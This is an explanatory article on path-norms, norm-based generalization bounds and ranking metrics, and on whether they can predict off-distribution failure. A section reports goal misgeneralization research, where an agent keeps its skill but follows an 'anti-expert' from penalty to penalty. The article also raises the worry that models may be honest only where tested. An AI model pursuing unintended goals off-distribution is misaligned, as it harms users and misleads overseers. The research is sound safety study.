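# Can path-norms and other capacity measures predict when learned behaviour fails off-distribution?

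## What would it mean to predict off-distribution failure from a model's weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. A network generalizes well if it also does well on inputs outside that collection. A capacity measure is a single number, computed from the trained network, that should be larger when the network generalizes worse. One such measure, the path-norm, adds up the products of the weights along every route from input to output.

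The mathematics behind these measures mostly assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, but systems in use often receive inputs from elsewhere. People who work on AI safety worry in particular that a model could be honest, or stay within its authorised task, wherever its developers trained and tested it, but fail to do so on other kinds of input. The question is whether a measure designed for inputs from the training source could also help predict these failures.

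### Networks, errors and gaps

Most of the theorems concern ReLU networks. These consist of neurons, usually in layers, with a weight on each connection from one neuron to a later one. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection and adds up the products together with a constant (the bias). It then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes the total on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1 and no bias turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 2·3 − 1·4 = 2, and the inputs 1 and 4 into zero, because 2·1 − 1·4 = −2 is negative. Output neurons leave out the ReLU step. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser definition in which connections may skip layers so long as they never form a loop. This definition covers most standard image-recognition networks, but not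 attention, which today's language models rely on.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. To estimate its error on new examples, researchers hold some examples back from training and measure the share it gets wrong, which is the test error. They usually assume that both sets come from one distribution, meaning that each example is drawn independently with the same probabilities. Shuffling a dataset and splitting it at random makes this more or less true. The generalization gap is the error on new data from that distribution minus the training error. A network with 1% training error and 6% test error has a gap of about five percentage points.

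Outside the laboratory, inputs can come from a different source than the training data, which makes them off-distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions recommender systems trained on American users and then used in other countries, and image recognizers trained on photographs and then given paintings. Suppose the network above gets 30% of paintings wrong. Its shifted gap, the error on the changed distribution minus the training error, is 29 points, of which five were already there and 24 come from the change. It is reasonable to expect a capacity measure to track the five, but expecting it to track the 24 as well needs a separate argument.

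The shifted gap is also a somewhat risky target. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, caution that choosing the network with the smallest shifted gap can mean choosing one with lower accuracy on both kinds of data. For example, a network that gets half the photographs and half the paintings wrong has a gap of zero.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows that the two gaps can be only loosely related. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-back examples like the training data. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where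 the right answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply the reverse, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Nobody could have told these copies apart with an ordinary test set. They all had the same architecture, so the difference in behaviour must lie entirely in their weights.

### Capacity, norms and steepness

Capacity is, loosely, the range of different functions that a learner can fit. A learner with too much capacity can overfit, which means it memorizes chance details of its training data and then does badly on new data. Counting the weights is the crudest way to measure capacity, and it is a poor guide for deep networks. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts the experiments that showed this. Networks reached zero training error even when the experimenters had replaced the labels with random ones, so they had enough capacity to memorize the data,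 yet very large networks overfit real data much less than one would expect.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it is no paradox for a flexible model to generalize well, provided it has a soft preference for simpler solutions among those that fit the data. If so, we need to measure the solution that training reached, not just the set of solutions it could have reached. This is roughly what a modern capacity measure is meant to do. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, allow such a measure to depend on the trained model, the training procedure and the training data, but not on held-out examples.

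Many capacity measures are norms or closely related to norms. A norm assigns a size to a list of numbers. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the list (3, −4), the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5. Size matters for generalization because large weights permit steep functions, and a steep function can change sharply to fit individual training examples. The standard measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit change in its input. For the one-neuron network 3·ReLU(x), it is 3. A low Lipschitz constant guarantees that nearby inputs get similar outputs, but not that any of those outputs are correct.

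### Kendall's τ and pairwise agreement

To judge a capacity measure, researchers train many networks, compute the measure for each, and check whether it ranks them in the same order as their generalization gaps. They usually score this with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the number of pairs of networks that the measure and the gap rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, suppose the measure is 10, 20 and 30 for networks A, B and C, and their gaps are 2, 6 and 5 points. B and C both have a larger measure and a larger gap than A, but C has a larger measure than B and a smaller gap. So two pairs match and one doesn't, and τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and a measure unrelated to the gap gives 0 on average.

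The coefficient is easier to understand as the share of pairs that agree. If a fraction p of the pairs agree and the rest disagree, τ = p − (1 − p), so p = (1 + τ)/2. In the example, p is two thirds. The formula is exact when there are no ties. In the version that Nakai and colleagues use, a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator, so it counts as half an agreement in p.

Jiang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, considered a measure that reflects how many layers a network has and is otherwise random. In their collection it would reach a τ of 0.362, which means ranking 68% of pairs correctly, without using any information from the trained weights. For this reason they also computed a stricter average that compares only networks differing in a single training or design choice. On that average, the same measure scores 0.11, or just over 55% of pairs, which is not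 much better than chance.

### Certifying, ranking and flagging

"Predicting failure" can mean at least three different tasks, and much confusion about capacity measures comes from treating success at one as success at another.

Certifying a model means proving an upper limit on its error. A norm-based bound is a theorem of this kind that limits the generalization gap using some norm of the weights and the number of training examples. Even a correctly proved bound is worthless as a certificate if it is too high to rule anything out, in which case it is called vacuous. When Gonon and colleagues evaluated their path-norm bound on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, it was roughly 30 orders of magnitude too large to match the error seen in practice.

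Ranking networks requires much less than certifying them. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation of the measure, so multiplying every value by 10^30 leaves τ unchanged. A measure that is useless as a certificate may therefore rank networks perfectly well, and the ResNet-18 result by itself is no evidence against the path-norm as a ranking tool. A valid certificate can also fail to rank. If a theorem puts the error of each of five networks below 10%, and the true errors run from 2% to 9%, it certifies all five without showing which is better. Valid bounds can even give the reverse of the true order. Dziugaite and colleagues cite published bounds that grow as the training set grows, while the actual generalization error shrinks.

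Flagging means identifying a bad model, perhaps with no other model for comparison. It needs a threshold, which a ranking does not supply, and its success depends on rare cases that an average hides. Suppose one of 100 models is dangerous, and a measure orders the other 99 perfectly but places the dangerous one at the safe end. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, so τ is 0.96, even though the measure has missed the dangerous model. A measure that put the dangerous model at the other end and ordered the rest at random would be far more useful for flagging, despite a τ of about 0.02.

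Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 capacity measures on about 1.6 million comparisons between networks. Several did well on average, but every measure had at least one change of setting, such as a different depth or width, for which it predicted the wrong direction every time.

A vacuous bound fails to certify good and bad networks alike, so treating the lack of a certificate as a warning would flag every network. Even a meaningful certificate no longer applies when the distribution changes if its proof assumes a single distribution.

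### Losing the skill, or keeping it for the wrong end

Off-distribution failure comes in two kinds, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in the same software agent. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it does not know at the start. During training, a bot visits the spheres in that order, and the agent learns to follow it.

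When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it loses its skill, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they leave the view alone and replace the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steers around the obstacles as well as before but follows the anti-expert from one penalty to the next, even though its observations include the penalties. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the model stays competent but pursues an unintended aim. The reward was correct throughout training, but it never distinguished visiting the spheres in order from following the partner.

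Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting (for example, a little tuning would bring the capability out) and that its behaviour there fit some other goal. The definition implies nothing about desires inside the network. Such a failure can be worse than incompetence. An agent acting at random would usually score 0 or 1 in this environment, while the one following the anti-expert scores well below zero. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an incompetent agent risks accidents, whereas a capable one with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

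Reducing one of these failures can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should reduce loss of skill, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes the system better at reaching the wrong goal.

This is awkward for capacity measures because the shifted gap counts all errors alike, whatever their cause. The large comparisons of these measures also use image classifiers, and Langosco and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred in that sort of supervised learning. If a measure predicted errors on blurred photographs well, that would therefore be evidence mostly about skill. Evidence about the other kind of failure has to come from experiments on aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour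 that follows what the developers intended.

### Why look at the weights at all?

The obvious way to find out how a model behaves in new conditions is to test it there. Yu and colleagues sort evaluation methods by the data they need. With labelled examples from the new conditions, one can measure the error directly. With only unlabelled examples, one can estimate it, for instance from how confident the model's outputs are. With neither, one has only the model and its training data. Developers are often in this last position before deployment, since they cannot list in advance the conditions their system will meet. The appeal of a number computed from the weights is that it would need no sample of those conditions.

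Test accuracy can sometimes be predicted from weights alone. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 tiny image classifiers and fitted a predictor that used only simple statistics of each network's weights. It explained more than 98% of the variance in test accuracy, and this kind of predictor could also rank networks trained on a dataset not used in fitting the predictor. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, find that a formula using only the final layer's weights tracks test accuracy across large image models and two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. They leave out data because training sets are now enormous and companies often keep them secret.

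However, both results concern accuracy on ordinary test sets. The tiny classifiers also did not overfit, so predicting their test accuracy was nearly the same as predicting how well training had gone.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a model's internal workings can reveal how it will behave off-distribution. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: accept if the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match, or accept only if they nest properly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like "())(", where the rules disagree, some networks followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first symbol.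 The researchers could usually predict which networks would follow the nesting rule from attention patterns observed only on familiar strings. But these patterns contain far more information than a single measure of size, and using them required knowing in advance which two rules to look for. For models in general, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalization failures as "a significant challenge" for interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings.

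The parentheses example also shows a limit of any method that uses only the weights. Li and colleagues scored nesting as the right answer. If they had scored counting as right instead, each network's passes and failures would have been swapped, even though its weights were the same. The weights determine what a network does on every possible input, but not which inputs it will receive or what its developers wanted. A measure computed from the weights can therefore only warn of failure if it is correlated with learning the unwanted rule, for example if networks that learn that rule tend to end up with larger norms than networks that learn the wanted one.

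## What is the path-norm and how is it computed?

The path-norm multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, ignoring their signs, and adds up the products, so that each weight counts according to its effect on the output. A large weight into a neuron has no effect if every weight out of that neuron is zero, but an ordinary norm still counts it. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro gave this reason when they introduced the path-norm in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) as a penalty to keep networks simple.

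### The path vector

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron has incoming weights 1 and −2, and the second has 3 and 0.5. The output neuron multiplies their values by 2 and −1. There are no biases, so the network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ + 0.5x₂).

It has four paths:

- x₁ → first neuron → output: 1 × 2 = 2
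- x₂ → first neuron → output: −2 × 2 = −4
- x₁ → second neuron → output: 3 × (−1) = −3
- x₂ → second neuron → output: 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5

The list of these products is the path vector, written Φ(θ), where θ is all the weights and biases. Here Φ(θ) = (2, −4, −3, −0.5). The L1 path-norm is the L1 norm of this list, 2 + 4 + 3 + 0.5 = 9.5. The L2 path-norm is its L2 norm, √(4 + 16 + 9 + 0.25) = √29.25, or about 5.41. Below, "path-norm" on its own means the L1 version.

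The path vector contains most of the information needed to run the network. A path is active for a given input if every hidden neuron on it has a positive total before the ReLU. The output is the sum, over the active paths, of each path's product times the input where it starts. With x₁ = x₂ = 1, the first neuron's total is −1, so its two paths are inactive, and the other two give f(1, 1) = −3 − 0.5 = −3.5. The path-norm is calculated as if all paths were active at once and none of them cancelled.

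The choice between L1 and L2 matters because a wide network can have a small L2 path-norm without being any simpler. Replacing the first hidden neuron with 100 identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.02 instead of 2, doesn't change the function. The L1 path-norm also stays the same, because the absolute values of the products along the 200 new paths still add up to 6. But the squares of those products add up to only 0.2, compared with 20 for the original two paths, so the L2 path-norm falls from 5.41 to 3.07. Neyshabur and colleagues used this kind of repeated copying to prove that, in networks with more than two layers, limiting the L2 path-norm does not limit capacity unless the width is also limited.

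### Biases, skipped layers and pooling

A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so it starts a new path. If the first hidden neuron had a bias of 4, that path would add 4 × 2 = 8 and raise the path-norm to 17.5. A connection that skips the hidden layer is a path with only one weight, so a connection from x₁ straight to the output with weight 5 would add 5. If the network has several outputs, the path-norm includes the paths to all of them.

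The 2015 definition applied to any loop-free network with a single output, including those with skipped layers, and its inventors mentioned the constant input as a way to handle biases. It did not cover pooling, which most image classifiers use to condense a group of values into one, usually their maximum or average. In 2023 Gonon and colleagues gave one definition that covers pooling, biases, skipped layers and several outputs. This let them compute path-norms, and the bounds based on them, for standard image classifiers such as ResNets.

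In their definition, many paths enter a max-pooling neuron, but only the one carrying the largest value is active at a time. The path-norm counts all of them because a different input could make any of them active. For a neuron that pools nine values, as in ResNets, this can overstate its effect by up to a factor of nine.

### One forward pass

Listing every path is impractical for all but toy networks. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) reports 3.84 trillion paths in a plain network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons each. ResNet-18, with 11.7 million weights and biases, has about 2 × 10^53. The count depends much more on depth than on the number of weights. ResNet-50 has less than a fifth as many weights as VGG-16, an older image classifier, but has about 10^136 paths, compared with 10^54 for VGG-16.

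In *Path-SGD* (2015), Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro pointed out that the sum can be rewritten as nested sums, one for each layer, and so computed in a single forward pass. When every weight is replaced with its absolute value and every input is set to 1, the network's output is the sum. In the example, the first hidden neuron gives 1 + 2 = 3, the second gives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 3.5 = 9.5.

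This works because nothing in the modified network is negative, so the ReLUs have no effect and the network only multiplies and adds. Expanding 2 × (1 + 2) + 1 × (3 + 0.5) gives one term for each of the four paths. The L2 version uses squared weights instead and takes the square root of the output. The hidden neurons then give 5 and 9.25, the output is 4 × 5 + 9.25 = 29.25, and its square root is 5.41. If every weight is set to 1, the output is the number of paths, which is how Lebeurrier and colleagues got their counts. Each of these calculations needs no data and takes about as much computation as classifying one image.

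The shortcut gives the wrong value when a network uses max-pooling. Suppose two paths, each with the product 1, meet at a max-pooling neuron. The path-norm is 2, but the forward pass gives max(1, 1) = 1, because the neuron passes on only the larger value. Gonon and colleagues found that the formula had been used without proof for simple layered networks, proved a general version, and showed with an example like this one that it fails once max-pooling is present. They correct this by replacing each max-pooling neuron, for this computation only, with one that adds up its incoming values. Average-pooling can lead to a smaller mistake in the L2 version, which has to square the pooling weights too. Averaging four values, for example, gives each a weight of 1/4.

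### Rescaling

If we multiply the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10, making them 10 and −20, and divide its outgoing weight by 10, making it 0.2, the network still computes the same function. The neuron's value is ten times larger and its outgoing weight is ten times smaller, so the two changes cancel. The path products don't change, since 10 × 0.2 = 2 and −20 × 0.2 = −4, so the path-norm is still 9.5. This property is called rescaling invariance.

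Other measures of size change under this rescaling. The sum of the squared weights, which developers often penalize during training, rises from 19.25 to 510.29. Another common measure is the product of layer norms. In the version most directly comparable to the path-norm, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in that layer. Originally the hidden layer's norm is 3.5 and the output layer's is 3, so the product is 10.5. After rescaling, the norms are 30 and 1.2, and the product is 36. A larger factor could make the product arbitrarily large without changing any output, which is a drawback in a measure meant to predict behaviour.

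The scale of the weights does affect training, though. In the *Path-SGD* experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network from two starting points that computed the same function, one of which had randomly rescaled neurons. Standard training methods did far worse from the rescaled one. Path-SGD, a training method built around the path-norm, produced identical learning curves from both. More recently, Lebeurrier and colleagues chose a good rescaling before training began and matched the usual accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in about two thirds as many passes through the data.

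The path-norm's invariance to rescaling relies on a property of ReLU, which is that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. GELU and SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU, have this property only approximately, so rescaling a neuron that uses one of them leaves the path-norm fixed but changes the function slightly.

The other limit applies to ReLU networks too. Rescaling is not the only way to change a network without changing its function, and some of the other ways change the path-norm. Suppose we add two more copies of the example's first hidden neuron, with outgoing weights of 100 and −100. The copies cancel, so the function stays the same, but the path-norm rises from 9.5 to 609.5. A network with a large path-norm may therefore compute a simple function. Theorists can avoid this problem by taking the smallest path-norm among all networks that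 compute the function, as *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) does for networks with one hidden layer, but the forward pass does not compute that minimum.

### What the path-norm says about steepness

The path-norm is never smaller than the network's Lipschitz constant, if we measure a change in the input by the largest change in any single coordinate. The exact constant is easy to find in the example, because the network has only four combinations of active neurons. If only the first neuron is on, the output is 2x₁ − 4x₂, which changes by up to 6 when each input changes by up to 1. If only the second is on, the output changes by up to 3.5. If both are on, the output is −x₁ − 4.5x₂, which changes by up to 5.5. If neither is on, the output doesn't change. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these values, 6, which is below the path-norm of 9.5.

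The general proof is similar. While the set of active paths stays the same, the output is a sum of path products times input coordinates. If no coordinate changes by more than δ, each path's contribution changes by at most δ times the absolute value of its product, so the output changes by at most δ times the path-norm. Along a straight line between any two inputs, the set of active paths changes only finitely many times and the output never jumps, so the bounds for the separate stretches add up to the same bound for the whole line. Gonon and colleagues prove the result this way for networks with pooling and skipped layers. It holds for all inputs, whatever distribution they come from.

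The example also shows why the bound is loose. The path-norm doesn't account for cancellation between paths, and the two paths from x₁ (2 and −3) partly cancel when both neurons are on. It also adds up paths that may never be active together. Biases make the bound looser still, because they add to the path-norm but not to the steepness.

The product of layer norms also bounds the Lipschitz constant, but never more tightly than the path-norm does. To see why, look again at the forward pass with absolute weights, where the hidden neurons gave 3 and 3.5. The path-norm uses both numbers: 2 × 3 + 1 × 3.5 = 9.5. The product of layer norms in effect gives every hidden neuron the larger one: 2 × 3.5 + 1 × 3.5 = 10.5. In a deeper network this overestimate can occur at each layer. A neuron's value in the forward pass is at most the total of its absolute incoming weights times the largest value in the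 layer before, and therefore at most the layer's norm times that value. The inputs are all 1, so after the last layer the limit is the product of all the layer norms. (With several outputs, the comparison holds for the largest path-norm of any single output, not for their sum.)

The path-norm and the product of layer norms agree if the network is balanced first. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weights by 3 and the second's by 3.5, and multiplying their outgoing weights by the same factors, makes the hidden layer's norm 1 and the output layer's norm 6 + 3.5 = 9.5, so their product is also 9.5. For a layered network without biases and with one output, the path-norm is the smallest product of layer norms that any rescaling can reach. Without balancing, the product can exceed the path-norm by any amount. If one hidden neuron has an incoming weight of M and an outgoing weight of 0, and another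 has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of M, the output and the path-norm are always zero, but the product of layer norms is M².

### Comparing two networks

The path vector can also limit how far apart the outputs of two networks are. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *Path-metrics, pruning, and generalization*, define the path-metric between two sets of weights θ and θ′ for the same architecture as ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁, which means subtracting one path vector from the other and adding up the absolute differences. They prove that on any input x the outputs differ by at most

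max(1, largest absolute value in x) × ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁,

provided that no weight or bias is positive in one network and negative in the other.

Setting the weight 0.5 in the example network to zero changes one path product, from −0.5 to 0, so the path-metric is 0.5. The output can therefore change by at most 0.5 on inputs between −1 and 1, and it changes by exactly 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. When shrinking some weights of θ towards zero gives θ′, the path-metric is the difference between the two path-norms, here 9.5 − 9, so two forward passes are enough to compute it.

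The condition on signs is necessary. A single neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 computes ReLU(x), and one whose weights are both −1 computes −ReLU(−x). Each has one path, and the weights along it multiply to 1, so the path-metric between them is zero. Yet at x = 1 their outputs are 1 and 0. Two separately trained networks will almost never have matching signs on every weight, so the theorem is mainly useful for comparing a network with a modified copy of itself.

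One such modification is pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting weights, usually the smallest ones. In the rescaled example, the smallest weight is the outgoing 0.2. Deleting it cuts the first neuron off from the output and removes 6 of the 9.5 units of path-norm, whereas deleting the 0.5 weight removes only half a unit. When Gonon and colleagues randomly rescaled the neurons of a ResNet-18 and then pruned 40% of it, the usual method lost considerable accuracy, while a method based on path-metrics lost none compared with pruning the original network. Without the rescaling, the two methods did equally well. Ordinary training seems to leave networks fairly balanced, so rescaling invariance may matter less in practice than in the constructed examples.

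### Basis paths

Path products are not independent of one another. Take one hidden neuron with three inputs and two outputs. It has six paths, but four of the products determine the other two. The product from input 2 to output 2, for instance, equals the product from input 1 to output 2, times the one from input 2 to output 1, divided by the one from input 1 to output 1. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, argue that dependent paths swamp the sum in large networks. They pick a set of independent "basis" paths from which one can calculate all the others. Some of these appear in the calculations only as multipliers, and others as divisors. The basis-path norm is the largest number among the absolute values of the multipliers and the absolute logarithms of the divisors. (The logarithm penalizes divisors close to zero, which would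 make other paths huge.)

A drawback of the basis-path norm is that it relies on a somewhat arbitrary choice of basis. That choice depends on how one numbers the neurons, so renumbering them can change the basis-path norm, while the path-norm stays the same.

### One name, several quantities

Researchers use "path-norm" for different quantities, so comparing their results requires checking which one they computed. The theorems on generalization mostly use the L1 version, while the large ranking studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Dziugaite and colleagues use the L2 version. In their 2026 benchmark on corrupted images, Nakai and colleagues use the name for a different quantity. They compute each layer's norm as the square root of the sum of its squared weights, then add up the logarithms of these norms. This gives the logarithm of the product of the layer norms, which does not use products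 of weights along paths.

Work on networks with one hidden layer uses another version. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* multiplies the absolute value of each hidden neuron's outgoing weight by the L2 norm of its incoming weights, then sums over the neurons. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) also mixes L1 and L2 but calls the result the PeSV norm rather than a path-norm.

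For the example network, before and after multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, the values are:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| L1 path-norm | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| L2 path-norm | 5.41 | 5.41 |
| "Path-norm" in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* | 7.51 | 7.51 |
| "Path-norm" in Nakai and colleagues | 2.13 | 3.14 |
| Product of layer norms | 10.5 | 36 |

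Listing every path in a large network is intractable, but a forward pass can compute the exact path-norm without listing them. Gonon and colleagues ran this pass on ResNets with up to 152 layers, although the L1 totals for all but the smallest were too large for 32-bit arithmetic. Nakai and colleagues used a substitute on the grounds that exact path-norms are "intractable at scale". Their substitute is not rescaling-invariant, so its success or failure in the benchmark is evidence about layer norms, but little evidence about the path-norm used in the theorems.

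## What do norm-based generalization bounds guarantee?

A norm-based bound limits the average generalization gap to the network's norm divided by the square root of the number of training examples, times a factor that depends on the network's shape. Older bounds use the number of weights instead of a norm. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) points out that these bounds can become trivial once the weights outnumber the training examples.

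Counting weights also gets the trend in test error wrong. In *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer on 50,000 small images of handwritten digits. Thirty-two hidden neurons were enough to reach zero training error, yet the test error kept falling as they added more. A bound that depends on a norm rather than on width is at least compatible with this result.

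### From the gap to random signs

If someone chooses a network before seeing any data, its average loss on n random examples will usually be within roughly 1/√n of its expected loss on new ones, for the same reason that opinion polls work. This argument fails for a trained network, because training uses the examples to choose the network and may choose one that does well on them partly by luck. The usual remedy is to bound the gap between the two losses for every network in some class at once, such as all networks of one architecture with a path-norm of at most r. If training always returns a network from that class, its gap can't exceed the largest gap in the class.

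To bound this largest gap, imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, which nobody trains on. A network's expected loss on new data is its average loss on such a sample, averaged over all the samples one might draw. The gap therefore comes down to n differences, each of them the loss on one new example minus the loss on one training example. Now toss a coin for each pair and swap the two examples if it lands tails. All the examples come independently from the same distribution, so swapping leaves every probability as it was, but it reverses the sign of that pair's difference. This means that we can give every difference a random sign without changing the average of the largest gap. Treating the two samples separately then gives

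average gap ≤ 2 × E[ max over f of (1/n) · (ε₁ℓ₁(f) + … + εₙℓₙ(f)) ].

Here f ranges over the networks in the class, ℓᵢ(f) is the loss of f on training example i, each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E averages over the signs and the training sample. The average on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which measures how well the losses of the best-suited network in the class can match random signs.

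Only the swap requires the training and new examples to come from the same distribution. If the training examples were photographs and the new ones paintings, swapping would put paintings among the photographs and change the probabilities. Bounds for a changed distribution need an extra term here. The rest of the proof concerns only the training inputs and works for any fixed set of them.

The complexity is easy to compute for the functions f(x) = wx, with w between −r and r, when all n inputs equal 1. The best match for a given set of signs is w = r if most are positive and w = −r if most are negative, which scores r·|ε₁ + … + εₙ|/n. With two inputs, the signs agree half the time, so the average score is r/2. With 100 inputs, it is about 0.08r. The complexity is proportional to the limit on the weight and shrinks like 1/√n, and the bounds for deep networks have the same form. Without a limit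 on the weights, a large network can match almost any signs, and the bound is useless.

### Peeling

The next task is to bound the complexity of a whole class of networks. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in a network's outputs, the complexity with the loss included is at most √2·L times the complexity of the outputs alone, measured by how well they can match random signs.

The path-norm limits whole paths rather than single neurons, so one neuron's weights can be huge if the weights after it are tiny. The proof therefore rescales the network so that the absolute incoming weights of each hidden neuron add up to 1. (If a neuron's incoming weights are all zero, its outgoing weights are set to zero too.) Rescaling changes neither the function nor the path-norm, but it moves the entire path-norm into the output layer, as balancing the earlier example network did.

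Now we can peel off the neurons, starting from the output. For a layered network with one output, it works like this:

1. The output is a weighted sum of hidden neurons, and the absolute weights add up to at most r. Its match with the random signs is therefore at most r times the strongest match, positive or negative, of any single hidden neuron.
2. That hidden neuron applies a ReLU. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so removing it can't reduce the best match on average. However, we need to allow for negative matches as well as positive ones, and this costs a factor of 2.
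3. Without its ReLU, the hidden neuron is a weighted sum of values from the layer below, with absolute weights that add up to 1. Its match is at most the strongest match among those values.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 removes one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the strongest match of any single input is on average at most √(2 ln(2d_in)/n), where d_in is the number of inputs. More inputs give more chances of a lucky match, but the logarithm keeps this effect small.

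### How the depth factor fell

Step 2 doubles the bound at each hidden layer. The 2015 bound by Neyshabur and colleagues therefore contains a factor of 2^(D−1), where the depth D is the number of weights on the longest path. For a network of depth 50, this factor is more than 500 trillion.

Golowich and colleagues gave a simple reason to suspect that the bound's dependence on depth came from the proof. A network with one neuron per layer can compute only what a single ReLU neuron could under the same limit on the product of the weights, so the true complexity of this class doesn't depend on depth.

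They got rid of the exponential factor by peeling a different quantity. Let S be the largest signed sum that any network in the class can reach, before dividing by n. Instead of bounding the average of S directly, they bound the average of exp(λS) for some positive number λ, and take the logarithm at the end. This is legitimate because the average of S is never more than (1/λ) ln E[exp(λS)], by Jensen's inequality. Each layer still doubles the average, but the doublings now end up inside the logarithm, where 2^D becomes D ln 2. With inputs between −1 and 1, the result is

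E[S] ≤ (D ln 2 + ln(2d_in))/λ + λr²n/2.

Increasing λ shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The best λ gives r·√(2n(D ln 2 + ln(2d_in))), and dividing by n gives a bound that grows only like √D.

In this version, r limits the product of layer norms, which can be far larger than the path-norm. Gonon and colleagues credit Barron and Klusowski (2019) with reaching the same rate for the path-norm itself.

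A bound can still grow exponentially with depth through its norm term. Golowich and colleagues also proved a bound with no depth factor, but it shrinks more slowly with the number of examples n, like n^(−1/4), and requires the product of the layers' norms to stay constant as the network gets deeper. They acknowledge that this requirement is restrictive, since the product is at least 2^D in a network of depth D if every layer's norm is at least 2. The path-norm has the same problem, because doubling every weight in a layered network without biases multiplies the path-norm by 2^D.

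### Theorem 3.1 of Gonon and colleagues

The earlier path-norm bounds applied to networks with one output and no pooling. Theorem 3.1 in the 2023 paper by Gonon and colleagues extends them to the wider range of networks that its definition of the path-norm covers. It states that

average gap ≤ (4σ/n) · L · C · r,

where C = √( D ln((3 + 2P)K) + ln( ((3 + 2P)/(1 + P)) · d_in · d_out ) ).

The symbols mean the following:

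- The average gap is the generalization gap, measured in loss rather than errors and averaged over all the training sets one might draw.
- n is the number of training examples, which come independently from the same distribution as the new example.
- σ reflects the size of the inputs. It equals √n if they all lie between −1 and 1, and is at most B√n if they lie between −B and B for some B above 1.
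- L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the outputs, with the L2 norm measuring the change.
- r is the largest path-norm among the networks that training might return.
- D is the depth, and d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs.
- P is the number of kinds of max-pooling in the network. Ordinary max-pooling is one kind, and passing on the second-largest value would be another.
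- K is the largest number of values that any max-pooling neuron receives, or 1 if there are none.

If the network has biases, their constant input raises d_in by one. Max-pooling neurons must not have biases. The leading factor of 4 is the product of 2 from the coin tosses, √2 from removing the loss, and √2 from choosing λ.

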